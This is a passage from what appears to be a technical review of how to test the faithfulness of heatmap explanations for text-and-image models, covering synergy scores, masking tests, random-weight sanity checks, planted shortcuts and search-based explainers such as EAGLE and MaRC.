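AttnLRP traces an answer's score backwards through the network's attention layers. LLaVA-CAM and TAM, which were designed specifically for models that take text and images, barely beat the random ranking. Ky and colleagues suspect that these two explainers mostly mark conspicuous objects. In one example, the model had to count scarves, but both explainers mainly highlighted a bright red mat and a person's torso.

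The random ranking reached 72% of AttnLRP's score. One reason is that every ranking hides the whole input at a budget of 100%, so the formula gives the same value for every explainer, namely the interaction of the two whole modalities. The standard deviations show that scores varied much more between inputs than between explainers.

To allow for this, Ky and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of the explainer from those of the input, the dataset and the model being explained. They estimated AttnLRP's lead over random at 0.029 and the leads of LLaVA-CAM and TAM at 0.008. All the differences are small, although they were statistically significant because there were so many inputs.

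The scores also depended heavily on the model. On RePOPE, the random ranking scored 0.126 with InternVL-3.5, higher than AttnLRP's 0.032 with LLaVA-1.5. Raw synergy scores can therefore be used to compare explainers on the same model, but a higher score on a different model doesn't mean a better explanation.

Some of the positive scores may arise because masking the question makes the model appear to need both text and image, even when the question is easy. This explanation fits the results of Fang and colleagues, in which the image alone supplied less than 0.03 bits for every model on every dataset.

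Two implementation details could have affected the explainers' ranking. AttnLRP ran without a rule that its developers recommend for image layers, because the rule caused numerical errors. Integrated Gradients used only five steps along its path, which can make its heatmaps less accurate.

### What a perfect explanation scores

The correct explanation is known for each toy classifier, so its synergy score can be worked out. A perfect ranking puts the key word and the key patch first. If there are many words and patches, the rationale contains both at almost every budget, so the synergy score roughly equals the interaction, which is +1 for "both needed", −1 for "either enough" and 0 for the other two.

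A random ranking scores nothing until the budget includes both key pieces. The later of the two appears, on average, two thirds of the way down the ranking, so the interaction adds to the score over only the last third of the budgets.

| Classifier | Perfect ranking | Random ranking, on average | Key pieces ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | +1 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Either enough | −1 | −0.33 | 0 |
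| Half the score from each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "either enough", the synergy score puts the rankings in reverse order, with the worst possible ranking scoring highest, the random one next and the perfect one lowest. For "half the score from each" and "text only", all rankings score 0, so the score can't distinguish good rankings from bad ones.

The average score over a dataset depends on its mix of cases. If each answer in the data of Javadov and colleagues behaved like the toy example of its type, a perfect explainer would average about 0.18 on film genres and a random one 0.06. In that dataset, 38.0% of answers needed both inputs, and either input alone was enough for 19.6%. On function parity, the random explainer would score higher, averaging −0.27 against −0.81 for the perfect one.

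The score therefore measures synergy between the marked pieces, and it measures faithfulness only for predictions that need both modalities. Ky and colleagues claim that an explainer gets a high score if and only if it finds text and image pieces that work together. The toy examples are consistent with this claim. But an explainer with a low score can still be faithful, because the model may not have combined the modalities at all.

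A synergy score is useful because some applications, such as those in medicine, may require a model to compare the scan with the notes. A model that uses only the text gets a synergy score of 0, however convincing its heatmap looks. Ky and colleagues therefore want auditors to ask whether the model combined the modalities, as well as whether the heatmap marks the right object.

Xiu and colleagues provide some support for using synergy this way. On POPE and MMBench, a general test of visual reasoning, models with more synergy lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image, with rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.81.

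Whether a model combines text and image is a property of the model itself, so a tester can check it without a heatmap. Four runs are enough: one with the whole input, one with the text masked, one with the image masked, and one with both masked. The explainer matters only for identifying which words and patches interact.

The tester can also use these four runs to correct the sign problem, by dividing the synergy score by the interaction of the whole modalities. A perfect ranking then gets 1 and a random one 0.33 in both the "both needed" and "either enough" toys. The division fails when the interaction is close to zero, as in the other two toys. Real inputs can also contain some pairs of pieces with synergy and others with redundancy, which partly cancel in the total.

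### Keeping and removing one modality at a time

Agarwal proposed a different test in 2025, also under the name "synergistic faithfulness". It requires two conditions for each modality *m*, while the other modality stays whole:

- Keep: |*f*(*x*) − *f*(only the marked parts of *m* kept)| ≤ a small tolerance
- Remove: |*f*(*x*) − *f*(marked parts of *m* removed)| ≥ a required change

An explanation passes if it meets thresholds for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness in both modalities, with each modality tested separately. Unlike the usual definitions, these conditions use absolute values, so an explanation passes the removal test if removing the marked patches makes the model much more confident, even though its comprehensiveness is negative.

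The tests work for "both needed", because removing either the key word or the key patch lowers the score to 0, and keeping it preserves the score. They also work for "half the score from each", as long as the required change is no more than 0.5. For "either enough", the correct explanation fails both remove tests, because the other modality is always enough to maintain the prediction. The keep tests don't help, since any explanation passes them, even one that marks nothing.

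For "text only", the correct explanation marks the key word and no patches. It passes both text tests but fails the remove test for the image, which no explanation can pass because no change to the picture affects the score. Agarwal most wants to expose this situation. In one version of his pneumonia example, the X-ray shows no sign of the disease and the model relies on the words "common cold" in the notes. A heatmap that falsely marks the lungs and an explanation that correctly leaves the X-ray unmarked both fail the remove test for the image.

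Agarwal allows a separate threshold for each modality, so the tester could require no change from an unused image, but would first have to know that the model ignores it. Another of his criteria measures a modality's influence by replacing it with a blank and recording how much the output changes. He takes a change near zero to mean that the model did not use the modality. For "either enough", blanking either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so the model would appear to use neither.

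The same criterion also sets a requirement for the explainer:

change in the explanation ≥ α × change in the output − β

Here α is a positive constant and β is a tolerance. The formula sets only a minimum for the change in the explanation, so it guards against understating a modality's role but not against overstating it, though Agarwal says it prevents both. If blanking the X-ray leaves the output unchanged, any change in the explanation meets the requirement, even the disappearance of a prominent mark on the lungs.

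This table compares the results for a correct explanation of each toy. It includes the joint fall, which comes from hiding the marked words and patches together:

| Classifier | Fall with marked patches hidden | Fall with marked words hidden | Joint fall | Synergy score | Agarwal's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | passes |
| Either enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | fails both remove tests |
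| Half the score from each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | passes if the required change is at most 0.5 |
| Text only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | fails the remove test for the image |

The joint fall is 1 in every row, so a correct explanation passes the joint test however the classifier combines the modalities. An explanation with unnecessary marks can pass too. For "text only", a heatmap that marks the key patch as well as the key word also gets a joint fall of 1. The separate falls show that marking the patch is an error, because hiding the word accounts for the whole fall and hiding the patch adds nothing. For "either enough", hiding the patch alone also has no effect, but neither does hiding the word alone, so the patch may be part of the evidence.

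## Checking the tests against explanations of known quality

The toy classifiers have known correct explanations because somebody wrote down their rules. A trained classifier has no such written rules, so if a heatmap gets a low score, the tester can't tell whether the heatmap or the test is at fault. Researchers therefore construct cases where they know that one explanation is better than another, and check whether the test ranks the better one higher.

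Such checks are still uncommon for text and images together. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed papers from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining multimodal models and found that the papers' evaluation methods were largely unsystematic. Several of the controls come from work on text alone or images alone.

### Random heatmaps

The easiest explanation to construct is a bad one. A heatmap of random numbers contains no information about the classifier, so a sound test should nearly always prefer a real explainer's heatmap. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, turned this idea into a measure for text-only tests, called *diagnosticity*:

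diagnosticity = P(the test prefers *u* to *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v*)

The study used heatmaps from four common explainers for *u* and random scores for every token for *v*. It compared six tests on film reviews and news articles. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best overall, while tests that only check whether the predicted label flips did worst. The tests could still give contradictory results on individual sentences. For "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME came last of the four explainers on sufficiency but first on the share of words that must be removed to flip the label.

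Diagnosticity depends on the assumption that real explainers are more faithful than random ones. If a random heatmap is more faithful in up to 30% of pairs, the measured diagnosticity can be wrong by up to 0.30. Chan and colleagues presume that such cases are rare, but attention rollout ranked LXMERT's words worse than chance. Two of their four explainers, LIME and leave-one-out, also have an advantage because they build their heatmaps by hiding words. A test that distinguishes every explainer from random ones may still rank two good explainers in the wrong order.

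For images, *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) reports that a random mask had a deletion area of 0.13 on a ResNet-18. SmoothGrad and gradient times input did only slightly better, at 0.08 and 0.10. Two versions of the paper's own explainer scored 0.13 and 0.21, no better than random. The paper calls deletion uninformative in most cases. Insertion separated the explainers from the random mask more clearly, with the random mask at 0.31 and the explainers at 0.44 to 0.85.

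The version with the worst deletion score had the best insertion score, which can happen when a mask captures enough of the evidence but not all of it.

Averages can also hide inconsistency between inputs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied reliability measures from psychological testing to the scores of individual image heatmaps. They found that masking scores can be too inconsistent to rank explainers reliably.

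### Heatmaps from a model with random weights

Real heatmaps are often smooth and follow objects, unlike random ones, which are usually scattered noise. A harder control applies the same explainer to a model that has learned nothing useful about the classes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, introduced two versions for image classifiers. In one, the tester replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the heatmap again. In the other, the tester trains the network on random labels. An explainer that describes the trained classifier should produce a different heatmap in each case.

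*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the explainers fully passed. Many of the others produced sensible-looking heatmaps of a handwritten zero even for a network that did no better than guessing. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the heatmap from guided backpropagation stayed much the same after the whole model had changed, while Grad-CAM's changed a great deal. In *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) mention the extreme case of an edge detector, which can draw a convincing heatmap without using the classifier at all.

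A faithful explanation must pass this check, but a meaningless heatmap can pass too, since it can also change with the weights. The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed, so the check gave no reason to prefer either.

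*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) ran the check separately on image classifiers and on BERT. After the researchers randomised BERT's weights, the median rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps was close to zero, as it should be. These results do not cover classifiers that combine text and images.

All these studies check explainers. To check a masking test, the tester can compute a heatmap from the randomised copy and then hide the marked patches from the *trained* classifier. This heatmap has the explainer's usual shapes but contains nothing the classifier learned. If it scores as well as the real heatmap, the test may be giving high scores to compact shapes or conspicuous objects. It may still legitimately score better than scattered noise, because a heatmap that follows edges will often mark the skunk. The difference between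 the real and randomised heatmaps' scores is therefore more informative than either score alone.

### Planted shortcuts

A good explanation takes more work to construct than a bad one. The developer can add a mark that predicts the label to the training data and train a classifier that relies on it. A faithful heatmap must then highlight the mark.

For images alone, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) pastes pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and adds one of three cues: a coloured patch, a background that goes with the class, or a tint over the whole picture. The cue matches the class in 50, 80 or 95% of cases, against 10% by chance. A second test set has random cues, so a drop in accuracy on it shows how much the classifier relied on them. The tint is difficult for masking tests because it covers every patch, so no small rationale can contain it.

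*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes, some of them very small, in crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds should not help with classification, so the paper assumes that the classifier uses the shapes.

Hasić and colleagues planted cues in both text and images and checked that their classifiers followed them. In pictures of digits, a 3 × 3 pixel marker in the corner indicated the class "0". In the accompanying text, a line starting with "Site:" gave away the label. On chest X-rays, a printed hospital tag indicated "abnormal". The researchers kept only inputs where the prediction followed the cue against the other evidence, which happened in 83% of cases for the marker, 77% for the text line and 97% for the hospital tag. They then measured the overlap (intersection over union) between each explanation and the cue:

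| Explainer | Corner marker | "Site:" line | Hospital tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasić and colleagues' own | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| MultiViz | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Input × gradient | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

An explainer can find the cue and still have low overlap with it. If it highlights one region that contains the cue and ten times as much background, the overlap is only 1/11, or about 0.09.

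The table rates explainers, but researchers could use the same heatmaps to check a masking test, which should give its best scores to the heatmaps that highlight the cue. This check would be easy to pass, because hiding a tiny marker barely disturbs the picture. A test could pass it and still fail on a large object, such as a skunk that covers 100 patches.

### Two models, one of which takes a shortcut

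A model can also take a shortcut in how it combines text and image. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of one architecture on questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The first copy's training grids included extra red squares that were not left of the circle, so it had to use the circle's position. In the second copy's grids, every red square was left of the circle, so counting red squares was enough. The second copy answered every question correctly on its own grids but only 49% on the first copy's.

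A faithful explainer should mark the blue circle for the first model only. MultiViz placed about 44% of its heatmap's weight on the reference objects for both models, while MultiSHAP placed 62% there for the first model and 69% for the second. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the explainers can't distinguish reasoning from the shortcut. The totals are weak evidence for this because the reference objects include the red squares, which both models use. An explainer could correctly stop marking the circle for the second model without lowering the total. The weight on the circle alone would be a better measure.

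They also count it as an error that EMAP, a method for measuring interaction, attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's performance to combining text and image. But a large interaction is plausible even though the model ignores the circle, because the model must use the words "red squares" to determine what to count and the picture to count them.

These two models could provide a strict check of a masking test. Hiding the blue circle should lower the first model's score and leave the second's almost unchanged. If both scores fall equally, whatever replaced the circle is probably disturbing the models.

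### Pairs with known contributions from text and image

Planted cues fix where the evidence is. Hasić and colleagues also fixed which modality matters. They paired a picture of a digit with a text record containing an independently chosen number. One classifier learned to predict the digit in the picture and another the number in the text. The table shows how often each explainer gave the larger share to the correct modality, for 100 inputs per classifier:

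| Explainer | Classifier that needs the image | Classifier that needs the text |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 94.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% |
| Hasić and colleagues' own | 100% | 100% |

Input × gradient looks excellent on the first classifier only because it usually favors the image, so checking a joint ranking requires both classifiers.

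Redundant cases have to be built differently. To study training, *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) adds a matching shortcut to the picture and to the end of its caption. The same data could provide a known "either enough" case, but the tester would first have to confirm that the classifier makes the same prediction from either copy alone.

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) constructs labels that depend on information the modalities share, on one modality, or on both together (synergy), but its modalities are lists of numbers instead of text and images. One of the estimators it tested gave a nonzero value for synergy in data constructed to have none.

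*TIB* (2026) pairs each of its real photographs with a matching caption and two captions misaligned in controlled ways. This controls how well the text and image agree, but not which parts of them a model uses.

Editing the model gives more direct control over what information it uses. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits language models to obtain pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations. For example, if a model answers "No" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because she is a singer, a faithful explanation must give that reason. The method has so far been applied to written explanations of text models, not to heatmaps of text and images.

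### Why human-marked regions cannot settle the question

Comparing a heatmap with regions that people marked, such as the box around the tennis racket, measures the heatmap's plausibility. On the X-rays with a hospital tag, a faithful heatmap would highlight the tag, even though a doctor would mark the lungs.

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, gave people a different task. Their explainer describes in words what influenced an image classifier and where. Annotators read each explanation and covered the parts of the picture it named with white rectangles, up to half of the area. In a second test, they covered everything else. The researchers did the same for two other systems, NLX-GPT and SAT, which write explanations or captions without examining the classifier's internal decision process:

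| Explanation | Prediction changed with the named parts covered | Prediction changed with only the named parts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Wojciechowski and colleagues' own | 88% | 66% |
| NLX-GPT | 60% | 84% |
| SAT | 50% | 80% |

The new explainer did best on both tests, but the result depends partly on what the annotators chose to mask. Its explanations were longer and could name large areas. One explanation of "lakeside" mentioned water in the lower half of the picture and mountains in the upper half. An annotator may cover more of the picture after reading such an explanation than after a short caption. Masking random rectangles of the same total area would show how much this matters.

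SAT's 50% also shows how often covering objects from an ordinary caption can change a prediction.

In a further experiment, the researchers switched off some of the classifier's internal units instead of using the white rectangles. Annotators chose up to five units based on each explanation. Switching them off changed the prediction in 66% of cases with the new explanations and about 20% with the others. This supports the claim that the new explanations were more faithful, although people still had to interpret the text.

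Wojciechowski and colleagues measured plausibility separately, by asking annotators how convincing the explanations were. Their explainer also scored highest there.

### Swapping left and right on an X-ray

Changing the text can reveal that a plausible image heatmap depends little on the text. In *That's the Wrong Lung!*, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2022) studied GLoRIA, a model that matches chest X-rays with sentences from radiology reports. Its attention weights form a heatmap over the X-ray for each sentence. They compared these heatmaps with boxes around the areas the sentences described. Their score is the probability that a random pixel inside the box ranks above a random pixel outside it. GLoRIA scored 69%, while random ranking would score 50%.

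They then swapped "left" and "right" in the sentences but kept the original boxes. If the attention followed the text, it should have moved to the other lung and the score should have dropped. On sentences about one lung, the score barely changed from the original 65%. Replacing the sentence with a random one also made almost no difference. The score dropped clearly only when the researchers used boxes from other X-rays, so the attention mainly reflected the image. A radiologist gave the heatmaps an average of 1.8 out of 5 for precision and 1.7 for how intuitive they were.

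McInerney and colleagues also tried to strengthen the link between the heatmaps and the text. A retrained version of the model scored 56%. Masking 30% of the words during training raised this to 61%, and fine-tuning on 30 annotated examples raised it to 64%. A version trained on random sentences scored 39%, so the pairing of text and image affected the heatmaps overall.

A tester who swaps "left" and "right" has to record both the match score and the heatmap, because a heatmap that stays in place does not by itself prove that the attention is unfaithful. If GLoRIA does not use these words when it matches sentences to X-rays, the heatmap is correct to stay in place. If the score changes but the heatmap does not, the heatmap fails to reflect something that affected the score.

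The same swap can serve as a control for a masking test. The tester computes one heatmap from the correct sentence and one from the swapped sentence, then uses each separately to mask the original pair. If the model uses the word "right", the heatmap from the correct sentence should score better.

### Explainers that search for a high score

Some explainers choose their rationale by a procedure very close to the masking test. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, present MaRC, which gives each word or pixel a mask value between 0 and 1. It mixes the original with a replacement in that proportion to form one input, and in the reverse proportion to form a second, which hides what the first keeps. Using gradients, MaRC adjusts the mask to raise the class score for the first input, which corresponds to sufficiency, and lower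 it for the second, which corresponds to comprehensiveness. Penalties keep the mask small and its marked areas connected. The researchers applied MaRC to text classifiers and image classifiers, but not to a classifier that takes both.

EAGLE, from *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), explains models that take text and images. It divides the picture into regions that follow visible boundaries, leaves the prompt whole, and adds one region at a time to a set *S*. At each step it chooses the region that most increases this value, summed over the answer's tokens:

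*F*(*S*) = P(token with only *S* visible) + 1 − P(token with *S* hidden)

With 64 regions, this *greedy search* tries 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets. The first probability is a point on the insertion curve, and the second is a point on the deletion curve. If the search and the test use the same replacement, the average of *F* for one token over the whole ranking therefore equals the insertion area minus the deletion area, plus 1. EAGLE searches for a high value of the score that Ky and colleagues use to compare explainers.

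Chen and colleagues removed each part of the objective in turn on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The last row shows iGOS++, an earlier explainer:

| Explainer | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| EAGLE, necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| EAGLE, both | 0.701 | 0.460 |
| iGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 |

Each part of the objective mainly improves the score it resembles. Without the necessity part, EAGLE does worse than iGOS++ on deletion. Similarly, MaRC's comprehensiveness on film reviews falls from 0.518 to 0.304 without the part that penalises evidence outside the rationale.

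Searching directly for evidence is reasonable if evidence means the parts of the input that can support a prediction alone and whose removal destroys it. An explainer that relies on attention or gradients may miss these parts. Under this definition, a high score is the intended result, so it would be odd to mark an explainer down for it.

The argument against it is that classifiers can react strongly to inputs unlike their training data. An ordinary heatmap benefits from such reactions only by chance, but a search tries many masked inputs and keeps those with the best scores. Brinner and Zarrieß had a related problem with a vision transformer, which often seemed to treat plain coloured backgrounds as evidence for particular classes, so they switched to a blurred background for that model.

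Further results for EAGLE are inconclusive. When LLaVA-1.5 gave wrong answers about objects in pictures, removing at most 10% of the regions corrected 77.5% of the answers using EAGLE's ranking and 37.5% using iGOS++'s. But this test again measures the model's response to hidden regions, and EAGLE's search optimises that response. The planted cues used by Hasić and colleagues provide a more independent test. EAGLE's overlap with the cues was 1.00 for the text line but only 0.11 for the corner marker and 0.07 for the hospital tag. Large regions may explain some of the low overlap on images.

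### Testing with a different replacement

If a search has found real evidence, its rationale should still do well when the test uses a different replacement. If it has exploited the classifier's reaction to black squares, much of its advantage should disappear. Suppose two searches on the skunk meme both use black, and the tester then measures comprehensiveness with two more replacements. The scores are invented:

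| Rationale | Black | Blur | Dropped tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Search B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary explainer | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Random block | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

When black is the only replacement, searches A and B look equally good. With the other replacements, A still beats the ordinary explainer, but B is barely better than the random block. B probably found patches where black squares happen to disrupt the classifier.

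A lower score alone is not enough to reject a rationale, because blur leaves more of the picture visible and lowers every score in the table. The tester has to compare the searches' scores with those in the other rows for the same replacement. The new replacement should also have different faults from the old one. Black and a flat mean colour both leave hard edges, so a rationale that exploits those edges could pass with either. A single reversal in ranking is weak evidence of exploitation, because the rankings of ordinary explainers can also change with the replacement.

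Brinner and Zarrieß partly followed this approach. For the vision transformer, MaRC used only blur in its search, but the test averaged the results for white, black, the mean colour and blur. MaRC still had the best sufficiency, at 0.139 against 0.146 for the next explainer, though its comprehensiveness was 0.596 against 0.658 for the best. The advantage on sufficiency was small, and we can't tell from the average whether it came mostly from blur. Separate results for the other three replacements would answer that.
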